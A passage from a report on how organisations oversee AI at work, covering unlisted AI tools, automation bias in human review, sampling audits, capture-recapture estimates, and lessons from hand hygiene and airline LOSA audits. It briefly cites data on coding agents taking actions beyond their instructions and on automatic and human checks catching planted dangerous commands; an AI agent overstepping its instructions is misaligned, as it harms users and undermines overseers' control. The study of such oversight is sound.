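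Beck and colleagues found no such effect in a much larger sample. The first three figures each worker saw were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no difference to how many later errors the worker caught. The question on every screen may explain why the results differ, since it prompted workers to look each time. The programmers had to decide for themselves whether to look, and a recent failure gave them a reason to.

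Expertise helps more consistently. In the programming experiment, beginners caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made their own identification and then saw an AI's. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both rates are low, perhaps because people who have committed to an answer need a reason to abandon it.

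Among the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. Professionals in offices and hospitals may therefore do better than the experiments with online workers suggest. But high stakes don't guarantee careful review. In Wu and colleagues' study, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

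*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for checking an AI agent's work that spells out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose an office uses AI to draft 200 letters a day, and its policy requires a person to check each one. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, the drafts need 16.7 hours of checking a day. A reviewer with 2 hours a day for this can properly check 24 drafts, or 12%, so the office would need nine such reviewers. If it has only one, and that reviewer signs off all 200 anyway, each letter gets an average of 36 seconds, but the record still shows full compliance.

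The reviewer's choice between skimming all 200 drafts and reading 24 properly depends on what a skim can catch. The table assumes that 10 of the 200 drafts contain a serious error and that a 5-minute check catches 80% of errors. It shows how many errors the reviewer would catch on an average day.

| Use of the 2 hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Skim all 200 and catch 5% of errors | 0.5 |
| Skim all 200 and catch 17% of errors | 1.7 |
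| Check 24 drafts chosen at random | 1.0 |
| Check the 24 riskiest drafts, if these contain half the errors | 4.0 |

Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in a session. Letters are a different task, but the example shows that checking a random sample isn't an especially good way to stop errors. Skimming stops more errors whenever a glance catches more than about one in ten.

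The office can also use the random sample to estimate how often the drafts are wrong. A week's sample covers 120 drafts. If the reviewer caught every error and found errors in six drafts, the office could conclude that about 5% of all drafts contained one, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%. A week of skimming would give no such estimate, because nobody would know how many errors the reviewer had missed. The sample has to be random because checking only the riskiest drafts would overstate the AI's error rate.

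Sampling can also lose more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time a check takes with the time lost to the errors it prevents. In its example, checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes, and an error that escapes takes 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. Checking every line saves time when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. For the office's 5-minute check, the threshold is 5/600, or less than 1%. The office should hire the other eight reviewers if an error in one of its letters would take 10 hours to put right.

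### When checking less catches more

The argument for reviewing only some of an AI's work is that reviewers' attention is limited and organisations can choose where to direct it. A fraud team, for example, can let software decide some transactions alone once random audits provide enough evidence that its errors are rare, while people handle the rest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested audits of different sizes on transaction data. In one dataset, people had to review 27.0% of transactions in total when the team audited 5%, 23.2% when it audited 10%, and 37.6% when it audited 30%. The 5% audit provided too little evidence to let the software decide many transactions alone, and the 30% audit itself took up too much of the analysts' time. The best audit size was 20% in two other datasets, where the team learned without delay which transactions were fraudulent, so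 10% isn't a general rule.

Aiming review at risky cases works only if something can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at signalling its doubtful answers. For the office with 200 drafts, review would take 6.5 hours a day with the first system and 4.9 with the second.

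Someone also has to deal properly with the cases the software flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target. In the basic version, an AI system detects 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags.

| Reviewers' success in correcting flagged errors | AI-flagged cases only | AI flags plus ordinary review |
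|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Perfect AI detection, with reviewers still at 80%, produced the same 21 and 27. In this model, improving the reviewers helps as much as improving the software. Ordinary review adds something at every level because it can find errors in cases that the AI did not flag. The rates are assumptions, though, and nobody measured them on real caseworkers. Evidence from practice is generally scarce. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

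The strongest evidence against checking everything by hand is a comparison with software. Anthropic ran its automatic check, called auto mode, on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it showed the testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked six that it had missed, so adding human review of this quality would have raised the total only to 943, or just under 90%.

Data from real use provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model rather than a person graded the harm.

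In its March article, Anthropic reported that auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Auto mode has since become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's subscription plans, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users had only a few such requests a week, they would at least not be reviewing each one right after approving fifty others.

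Automatic checks may be weakest where something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, and did not test human reviewers, so it isn't known whether an expert in the field would have noticed the gaps.

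## How large the gap is

The tool gap is the best measured of the three, yet estimates range from one worker in ten to seven in ten. Researchers have studied the review gap in experiments but have rarely measured it in ordinary offices. Nobody has measured the use gap across organisations, because that would require comparing what each tool is approved for with what people do with it, and few organisations record both.

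The table sets out the main estimates from earlier sections. The last column gives the likely error in reading each figure as a measure of the gap in an ordinary workforce.

| Gap | Estimate | Population | Date | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 5% of declared AI systems were in the public register | 70 Dutch government organisations | 2024 | Too low for systems in use, but too high if undeclared AI counts |
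| Tool | Almost 10% used a tool the employer bans or would disapprove of | UK workers (Deloitte) | May to June 2026 | Too low, because people under-report |
| Tool | 71% had used unapproved consumer tools | UK employees (Microsoft) | October 2025 | Too high for all workers |
| Tool | 47% of generative AI users had a personal account | Netskope's customers | October 2024 to October 2025 | Too low for personal use, because it omits phones; too high for unapproved use |
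| Use | 89% of assessments of coding agents mentioned tasks other than coding | JetBrains technical staff | Summer 2026 | Too high, because nobody checked which tasks were approved |
| Review | 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it | AI users in 47 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | Winter 2024–25 | Too high for required checks, because it includes trivial cases |
| Review | 86% did not refuse a planted dangerous command | Anthropic's paid testers | Published August 2026 | Probably too high, because their own files were not at risk |

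The methods all show that lists leave out AI that people use and that reviewers let through errors they are supposed to stop, but the estimates of how much differ. For the tool gap, most of the difference comes from definitions and samples, and some comes from when the data were collected. Henseke cites British figures in which the share of workers using AI software rose from 15% to 24% in about nine months, so surveys a year apart should differ.

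Under-reporting is harder to measure. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, note that self-reported AI use can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use, and found a significant gap. Embarrassment could explain it, but The Hechinger Report notes that students may also overestimate their peers' use because AI is so visible on campus.

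### One behaviour, measured three ways

A fairer test measures one behaviour by several methods. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, did this with people who answer paid research studies on the platform Prolific. They do piecework rather than office work, but they also have reasons to keep quiet about using AI.

In July 2026 the researchers asked 504 workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 workers saw short lists of statements and reported only how many were true. Some versions of each list had an extra statement about using AI. If the average count were 1.20 without that statement and 1.34 with it, about 14% of workers would have counted it as true, though nobody could tell which ones. The actual estimate from this method was 14%, too close to 11% to show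 that anonymity made people more willing to admit using AI.

The third method used chat histories and Prolific records donated by 408 workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. This group does not represent all workers, since only about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. But even if nobody else had ever used AI on a study, 68% of that 63% would be 43% of all workers, three times the estimate from the lists.

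Fear of admitting AI use doesn't explain this well, because the lists should have removed that fear. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of social desirability bias, warns, though, that such techniques can fail by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive. Forgetting is another possibility. The 387 workers other than the 21 heaviest users averaged fewer than seven assisted submissions each over as much as three years. Someone who once pasted a single question into ChatGPT may not remember it, or may not think of it as help.

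The 68% could also be too high. A language model decided which chats had helped with a study, and the researchers checked its decisions against human judgements on 100 submissions, too few to rule out rare mistakes. Because the figure counts anyone flagged even once, rare mistakes can inflate it when workers have long records. If the model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 submissions, a worker who had made 1,000 submissions without any AI would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being flagged at least once.

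The share of submissions is more reliable. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930, or 1%. The true share could still differ somewhat, because three quarters of the donors also used other AI services more than once a month and the researchers did not have those histories. The records support both "most of these workers have used AI" and "AI affects hardly any of their work", and an employer can't learn which matters more from a survey that asks only whether workers have ever used AI.

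People also misjudge what they use AI for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described their AI use and then donated their chat histories, and only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They underestimated how often they asked for answers to subjective, personal questions. When they saw the analysis of their own histories, 92% agreed that it was accurate. The chats were not specifically about work, but the finding suggests that a questionnaire may mismeasure the use gap even when staff have nothing to hide.

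### What hospitals learned from hand hygiene

Hospitals have spent years comparing self-reports, observers and sensors as ways to measure compliance with a much simpler rule, on hand cleaning. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists five moments when staff should clean their hands, such as before touching a patient.

Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022) surveyed 93 physicians and 225 nurses in six German hospitals, where trained observers also watched ward rounds, for *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one’s hand hygiene compliance?* Physicians said they disinfected their hands before 93% of aseptic tasks, such as changing a dressing, but the observers recorded 32%. After contact with a patient, physicians reported 88% and the observers recorded 75%. Overestimation was greatest at the moments when compliance was lowest. Fewer than a third of the staff answered the questionnaire,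 and more careful staff may have been more likely to reply, which could explain some of the difference.

The observers worked openly, so the physicians' usual rate may be below 32%. People behave better when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* matched 3,047 pairs of open and secret observations in one teaching hospital. Staff complied 78% of the time when they knew they were being observed and 55% when they didn't. The difference was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians.

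An observer and a sensor might also disagree because they measure differently. In a Brazilian intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* used both at once to check for this. Observers recorded 64.7% compliance and the sensors 70.6%, so the two methods roughly agreed. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded 40.3%. Most of that drop must therefore come from a change in staff behaviour, although the sensors also ran through the night, when the work may be different.

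The systematic review *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) found nine studies that compared routine open audits with another method used at the same time. The effect of being observed ranged from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%, but the studies had poor methods. The effect also faded quickly. In one study, staff cleaned their hands 4.1 times an hour before an audit, 5.7 times during it and 3.9 times two hours later.

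These results matter most for the review gap. In the Melbourne survey, about half of AI users said they regularly checked output and took similar precautions, but the hospital evidence suggests the real share is lower. Staff would probably review AI drafts more carefully than usual during an announced inspection. Asking about a particular task, such as checking the figures in a client report, should give a more accurate picture than asking whether people check AI output in general.

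There is no standard correction for self-reports. Lamping and colleagues cite a Thai study in which staff reported 82% compliance with hand hygiene and observers recorded 23%, and a study of three German hospitals where the figures were 77% and 75%. Hospitals all want staff to clean their hands, but employers differ over AI, so workers may overstate their use in one office and understate it in another.

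Most hospital hand-hygiene sensors can track only three of the five moments when staff should clean their hands, and they cannot judge whether someone washed properly. *Should automated electronic hand-hygiene monitoring systems be implemented in routine patient care?* (Gould, Hawker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 publications and did not yet recommend routine use. Compliance rose when hospitals combined sensors with reminders or feedback, but usually returned to its old level afterwards. Clinicians complained that the systems often told them to clean their hands when they thought it unnecessary. AI usage logs also leave out context about the situation in which someone acted.

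### A firm of 10,000 people

The Melbourne survey allows a rough estimate of how many people an inventory of official tools would miss. Among AI users, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Both percentages are of the same group, probably the 73% who ever use AI at work, since the survey treats only the other 27% as non-users. If the group is only the 58% who use it at least every few months, the estimate is smaller.

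At least 28% of users (70 − 42) and at most 58% (100 − 42) used free public tools and no tool from their employer.

| Share of AI users with public tools only | If 5,800 of the 10,000 use AI | If 7,300 use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1,624 | 2,044 |
| 45% | 2,610 | 3,285 |
| 58% | 3,364 | 4,234 |

The true share is probably nearer the top of this range. For it to be 28%, another 30% of AI users would have to get their tools from neither source. The survey reports one other source, public tools that workers pay for themselves, and only 18% used those. If everyone picked at least one of the three answers, all 58% without an employer's tool relied on public ones, free or paid.

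But about 23% of the workers in the sample were self-employed or owned a business, and so had no employer. If the proportion is the same among AI users, and none of these people ticked the box for employer's tools, then the 42% who ticked it make up 55% of the AI users who work for an organisation, leaving 45% with only public tools. On the larger base, this gives a range of about 3,300 to 4,200 people in the firm, or roughly a third to two fifths of its staff.

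This figure does not measure rule-breaking, because some employers allow public tools and others have no policy. It also leaves out people who use both official and public tools. The figure is two years old and would probably be lower today, because Netskope's data suggest that many companies have since moved staff to official accounts. It would have been lower even then for a firm in an advanced economy, because 35% of workers in those economies never used AI. Those who did got their tools from the same sources, in nearly the same proportions, as users elsewhere.

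### Estimating the tools that nobody has listed

The calculation above counts people. An organisation can estimate the number of tools by comparing two incomplete lists, a method first developed for counting animals. Ecologists catch some fish, tag and release them, then catch some more. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that tags are unnecessary if each catch produces a list of names, because merging the lists shows who was caught twice. Epidemiologists use this to estimate how many cases of a disease went unreported.

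Suppose a company has 40 AI tools in its register and finds 120 in its network logs, and that 30 tools are on both lists. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The logs include 30 of the 40 registered tools, or 75%. If they include 75% of all the company's tools, the total is

40 × 120 / 30 = 160,

and the register covers 40 of 160, or 25%. The two lists together name 130 different tools, so about 30 are on neither. With small lists, researchers adjust the formula slightly, as in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*. Here, the adjusted estimate is 159, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 135 to 183.

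That interval accounts only for chance. The method assumes that being in one list doesn't affect a tool's chance of being in the other, and that every tool is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. A popular product will probably be in both the register and the logging software's catalogue, while a script that one analyst wrote will be in neither. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* points out that such differences between individuals make lists overlap more than they otherwise would, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that this makes the estimated total too low.

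In the example, 90 of the 120 tools in the logs are unregistered. If the logs include 75% of registered tools but only half of unregistered ones, there are 180 unregistered tools out of 220 in total, and the register covers 18% of all tools. If the logs include only 30% of unregistered tools, the total is 340 and the register covers 12%.

Estimating a total from the overlap between two lists fails when the lists depend on each other completely, as in the Dutch audit. The public register contained 22 of the 433 systems that government organisations declared to the auditors. Treating those 22 as the overlap gives an estimated total of 22 × 433 / 22 = 433, as if the declarations had missed nothing. But the same organisations supplied both lists, so a system they didn't know about could not be on either.

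The estimate can also be too high. AI features inside office software may be in the register, because the purchasing department knows about them, but not show up in the logs, which makes the overlap too small. Poor matching also shrinks the overlap. If the company fails to recognise five of the 30 shared tools because the lists use different names, the estimate rises from 160 to 192. Tools that come and go between the two dates can also distort the estimate, so both lists should cover the same month.

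Adding a third list, such as expense claims or an anonymous survey, would let the company test whether the lists depend on each other. Epidemiologists recommend at least three, although the French review found only one study that had used that many. More lists would not help count AI use that none of them could include, such as a chatbot on a private phone that nobody mentions.

### A large gap may carry a small risk

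A company with 120 tools missing from its register doesn't necessarily have 120 problems, because much unlisted use is probably drafting. Ulloa and colleagues surveyed Microsoft product managers and found that, of those without staff to manage, 73% used AI to draft or refine documents, 52% to summarise them and 33% to write emails or other messages. Only 22% used it for research or data analysis. These managers used official tools, but there is little reason to think that people with unofficial tools mostly use them for anything more unusual.

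Drafting is not always harmless, though. In the same survey, most people managers who described using AI for management said it helped them evaluate employees, for example by summarising colleagues' feedback. That output could affect someone's pay. The EU AI Act lists AI intended for evaluating workers as high-risk, but a general assistant that rewords a manager's comments may fall outside that category. The Australian report with invented references also involved using AI for drafting.

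Use can also be very concentrated. In the Prolific records, 21 of the 408 workers made 64% of the submissions that used ChatGPT's help, and without them the overall rate would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.4%. These 21 were not simply the busiest workers. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others, and they paid for all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. An employer would therefore be unlikely to find its heaviest undeclared users by looking at the work it had rejected.

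However, the heaviest users may not be the riskiest. Uploading one confidential contract can do more damage than using AI to polish a thousand emails. Suppose a firm has 1,000 unlisted uses of AI. In 950 of them, people tidy up text, with an expected loss of £10 a year each, and in the other 50 they handle customer data or decisions about staff, with an expected loss of £5,000 each. The 50 account for £250,000 of the £259,500 total, so a firm that listed only the other 950 would record 95% of these uses but only 4% of the expected loss.

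The losses are invented, and hardly any firm could supply real ones. But a firm can rank uses without exact losses, as long as it knows what goes into the tool and who acts on the output. Counts of tools or users don't include that information.

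## How oversight could work when declarations are incomplete

When an organisation's list of AI systems is incomplete, some duties still work and others fail without anyone noticing, depending on what triggers them.

| Duty | What sets it off | If nobody has listed the system |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier registers a high-risk product | Putting the product on the market | The duty still works |
| An employer avoids banned uses of AI | The use | The duty applies, but nobody may notice a breach |
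| An employer tells workers about a high-risk system | The use | The duty applies, but managers can't announce a system they don't know about |
| An organisation classifies, assesses and monitors a system | In practice, the entry in the list | Nothing happens |
| An organisation reports a serious incident | Harm | The duty works only if someone connects the harm to AI |
| A lawyer cites only real judgments | The court filing | The duty still works |

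Large purchased systems are easy to list because several people already hold records of them. When a company buys software that ranks job applicants, the purchasing team has a contract, the finance team pays an annual invoice, and IT staff connect the software to the personnel database. Any of them could point out if it were missing from the list. An employee who opens a free chatbot creates none of these records, and a home-made agent may not have a name to list.

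It is also unclear whether the EU AI Act's duties for deployers cover AI use that the employer never approved. Canale and Soulis do not claim that an employer is the deployer of a tool an employee uses without authorisation. If the employer is not the deployer, some employers may prefer not to find out about unapproved use, because knowingly letting staff use a chatbot looks a lot like authorising it.

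### Bans

In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) modelled how well employers control the AI tools that staff use through personal accounts. They concluded that a ban leaves almost as much risk as doing nothing.

Their model has five levels, from a bare ban to continuous monitoring. Its main input is coverage, the share of seven kinds of security software that the employer runs, such as a gateway that blocks websites or a program that inspects outgoing files. From this it calculates a gap, the share of the protection in published AI risk frameworks that the employer cannot enforce on personal accounts. Bello and Hastings assume that an employer with no such software can enforce only a quarter of what the frameworks cover, which gives a starting gap of about 0.77. The gap then shrinks as coverage grows:

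gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × coverage)

| Level | Kinds of security software (of 7) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimised | 7 | 0.08 |

The conclusion about bans is an assumption of the model. Bello and Hastings define Level 1, which is both the ban and the baseline, as a policy with no security software, so its coverage is zero and the formula gives the ban no effect. They tested other values for the enforceable quarter, from 0.15 to 0.40, and the gap always shrank from one level to the next because the formula reduces it whenever an employer adds software. Bello and Hastings say the model shows directions and is not empirical, but Canale and Soulis cite it as a finding that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

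A ban backed by a gateway that blocks chatbot sites would score 0.67, because the gateway counts as one kind of software. With three kinds, the ban would score 0.47, the same as "Guardrails", the level at which staff also get approved tools and training. Bello and Hastings assigned no number to training or approved tools because they thought they could not justify one. That was sensible, but it means the model can't be used to compare an employer that bans AI with one that offers a good assistant.

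The effect of a ban depends on how many people it stops and how many it drives to their phones. Suppose staff attempt 1,000 risky uploads a year, 800 on work laptops, where software blocks half, and 200 on phones, where nothing is blocked. In total, 600 get through. Suppose also that after a ban, half of the remaining attempts happen on phones. Then 75 of every 100 attempts get through, so the ban reduces the number that get through only if it cuts attempts by more than a fifth, to below 800.

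Bans do stop some people. In the Melbourne survey, about 4% of all workers never used AI and said one reason was that it was not approved or allowed. The one Australian infrastructure company where shadow AI was not common had blocked unapproved tools early.

Blocking unapproved AI sites does not stop employees from reaching them on a private phone with mobile data. Bello and Hastings describe a US community bank where an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US financial regulator in May 2026, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Tighter access could help even when an employee uses a private phone, because the employee has to obtain the data before uploading it.

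### Better approved tools

An employer can also try to make personal tools unnecessary by providing an approved one. The best evidence that this works is Netskope's European data, which suggest that an approved tool replaces much personal use but doesn't end it. Bello and Hastings cite research in which most people who use AI at work had first used it elsewhere, so an approved tool often has to replace an existing habit.

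Approving a tool doesn't by itself protect data either. Within about twenty days of Samsung allowing ChatGPT, three engineers had leaked source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting by submitting them to it. Employers that approve a tool therefore need a contract that stops the supplier from training on what staff type, and they need to tell staff what they may type.

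Besides paying the licence fee, an employer that supplies an approved AI tool takes on the risk that staff will use it for tasks nobody has assessed. But the employer can ask people how they use the tool and look at the logs, which is more than it can do with a free account on someone's phone.

### Mandatory discovery scans

A regulator could require organisations to scan their own networks and computers for AI before they sign the inventory. Each organisation would compare the results with its inventory and report how many tools were missing from it. Canale and Soulis usefully add that every report should state what the scan could not detect, so that nobody assumes there are no agents just because the scan found none.

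Canale and Soulis's detector shows employees a notice that sets out the company's policy and the approved alternatives. They prefer this to blocking unapproved agents because, they argue, most people who use them do so in good faith, and an employer that blocks too early pushes use onto personal devices and loses its partial view of that use. Both arguments are plausible, but Canale and Soulis have not yet measured whether the notices change what people do. They also recommend testing how often the notice should appear, since employees could get used to dismissing one that returns every hour.

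A scan takes about 0.15 seconds and costs almost nothing to run. Keeping the catalogue of AI tools up to date and meeting the legal conditions for monitoring employees take more work. Even if it contains no prompts, an hourly record of active tools shows over time when someone works with an agent. A report that names only the laptop is usually personal data too, because most laptops have one user.

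Under the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for such monitoring and must collect no more data than it needs. Employees' consent is rarely a sound basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. A private company would normally rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, but public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks. Canale and Soulis advise any organisation that scans every laptop every hour to assume it needs a formal assessment of privacy risks.

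French law also requires employers to tell staff about a monitoring device before using it to collect information about them. A company with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult its works council, the body that represents staff, before introducing the device. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

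These rules do not forbid discovery scans, but they make some designs much easier to defend than others. A monthly scan for the names of AI tools, with results that only a few people can see, is a modest intrusion, while software that records everything employees paste into a browser is a serious one. A regulator that demands complete inventories without limiting how they are compiled could push employers towards such software.

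### How airlines observe routine flights

Airlines found a way to observe ordinary work with the workers' agreement. In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new course on crew teamwork, and its managers wondered whether pilots applied the lessons on normal flights. They couldn't tell from their existing checks, because pilots tend to follow every rule when they are being examined. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes how researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with Delta and later Continental Airlines.

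The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, gives the procedure in the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance that the FAA still lists as active:

1. Managers and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together. They send every pilot a letter promising that the observations are confidential and will not lead to discipline.
2. They choose observers whom pilots trust, mostly active pilots from the same airline, and train them for two or three days.
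3. On a regular flight, the observer asks the crew for permission to sit in the spare cockpit seat. If the crew refuses, the observer takes another flight.
4. The observer records the problems the crew met, the errors it made and how it handled them, but no names, dates or flight numbers. The observer interrupts only if the flight is in serious and immediate danger.
5. A group from both sides checks the recorded errors against the airline's manuals and deletes any that break no written procedure.
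6. The airline chooses what to improve, tells the pilots, and repeats the audit about three years later.

The FAA contrasts LOSA with flight recorders, which show when an aircraft exceeded its limits, and pilots' voluntary reports, which explain what went wrong from their point of view. Both require an event to record or report, whereas LOSA also covers the many flights on which crews make small errors and correct them. Most AI errors in an office probably never become incidents either.

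US airline crews made at least one error on 64% of flights in 1,310 observations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005). The foundation reports elsewhere that one operator's first audit found errors on 94% of flights. The FAA suggests that if 5% of crews miss a required callout, the problem may be those crews, but if 50% miss it, the problem is probably the callout procedure.

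Continental's results are the main evidence that LOSA helps. Between its audits in 1996 and 2000, approaches that did not meet the airline's criteria for a stable landing fell by 70%. Continental also trained every pilot in managing errors between the audits, so the fall reflects the whole programme and not just the observation. There was no comparison airline, and the figure comes from a Continental manager quoted by LOSA's developers, but the change is large and in something observers could count.

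Smaller improvements are hard to tell from chance. The FAA gives an invented example in which an airline's unstable approaches fall from 16% to 12% of flights and the airline concludes its changes worked. With 300 flights in each audit, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in six even if nothing had changed. The airline would need about 1,200 flights in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement that size.

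The audit takes 6 to 12 months from planning to the final report, and in 2005 the firm that runs most audits charged between $50,000 and $100,000. Observers can spend three or four hours writing up one flight, and at that rate 300 flights would take at least 900 hours. The firm refuses to work for an airline that has not signed an agreement with its pilots. By 2003, after more than 2,200 flights, it knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot because of an observation.

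### An office version of LOSA

Inspectors could apply the same idea to AI by sampling finished work instead of flights. They might choose 200 letters, reports and decisions at random and interview each author about how they produced the document, which tools they used and what they checked. At two hours each, this would take one person about ten weeks. Unlike a scan, the interviews could also reveal AI use on private phones, if the authors were willing to talk.

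Continental adapted LOSA from the cockpit to flight dispatch and ground crews. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* describes a version for aircraft maintenance and ramp work that more than 100 technicians and ramp staff helped test. Adapting LOSA to office work would require bigger changes.

LOSA's verification group can delete a false "error" because it can check the observation against the airline's manuals. Many employers have no AI policy, or one limited to "use AI responsibly", so inspectors there could describe how people use AI but couldn't count violations. For a first audit, the description may be more useful than a count.

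Leaving out the flight number hides an airline crew among hundreds of others, but leaving out a name doesn't hide the only person in a company who writes press releases. An outside body could protect that person by pooling results from many employers and reporting only on groups above a certain size. Airlines already share anonymous data this way, so each can see whether a problem is its own or the whole industry's.

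An observer who learns that a nurse pasted medical records into a public chatbot may have to report it, because the hospital could have a legal duty to act. Any confidentiality agreement with staff would have to list such exceptions in advance and keep them few enough that staff still talk to the observer.

This kind of inspection needs someone to sign an agreement on the workers' behalf. Pilots usually have a strong association to do this, but many office workers have no union. For airlines without a pilots' association, the FAA advises involving representative pilots. In countries with works councils, the legal duty to consult them could serve the same purpose, so the privacy rules that complicate scanning might make such inspections easier to set up.

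The hand-hygiene studies found that people behave better under observation, so an office audit would probably understate careless use. Secret observation would avoid that, but it would destroy the trust the method depends on and conflict with French law. Asking about work that is already finished is a reasonable compromise, because staff can no longer check the draft more carefully.

### Amnesties and reporting without punishment

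An amnesty invites staff to declare the AI they already use, for a limited time, without punishment. It should work best for people who stay silent because the rules are unclear, and worst for those who fear that colleagues will think them lazy. No trial of an AI amnesty appears to exist, so the case for it relies on the example of aviation.

How the employer treats declared tools probably matters more than the promise. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unofficial IT systems that organisations had discovered. Some organisations phased them out or replaced them, while others kept them and had either the IT department or the business team manage them. If an employer removes every tool that staff declare, few people will declare anything the following year.

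Regulators may object that an amnesty rewards people who broke the rules, and LOSA's data give this objection some support. In more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines, crews that deliberately departed from procedure were two to three times as likely to make other errors or mishandle threats, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentionally Noncompliant*. Harder flights don't explain this, because the number of threats was about the same however often crews broke the rules (Flight Safety Foundation). Careless crews might both break more rules and make more errors, in which case enforcing one procedure would not prevent the other errors. Still, a manager would be unwise to assume that every shortcut is harmless and based on expertise.

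Cord and Powell (2024) interpret deliberate departures differently. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, they report that 40% of 700 observed flights in the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command included at least one, and they propose treating these as signs of a flawed process. The two findings are compatible, because a rule that crews often break may well be a bad rule, and the crews that break it may still be less careful in general.

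An organisation can stop a practice without punishing the people who disclose it. The FAA expects LOSA to identify "false expertise", meaning shortcuts based on mistaken ideas about safety, so that airlines can correct them. An employer could similarly protect anyone who declares a tool, but discipline someone who keeps uploading customer data after a clear instruction to stop.

### Duties on suppliers

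Suppliers know when they add AI to a product, but their customers often don't. A duty to notify customers in advance, and to leave the new feature off until the customer turns it on, would alert them to additions that staff and scans can't reliably detect. Thousands of customers could update their inventories from a single notice.

Suppliers could also have their agents identify themselves to the services they contact. Canale and Soulis point out that such agents would be much easier to detect than ones that have to be recognised from their behaviour. This would help with commercial products, but not with scripts that analysts write themselves, which have no supplier to regulate. Suppliers of free chatbots are also badly placed to help, because they would have to read people's conversations to learn which personal accounts are used for work.

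The drawback for customers would be the volume of notices. A company with 300 software suppliers might receive several a week, and suppliers worried about fines would have reason to label everything as AI. Limiting the duty to features that generate text, rank people or take actions would keep the notices worth reading.

### Rules about decisions instead of tools

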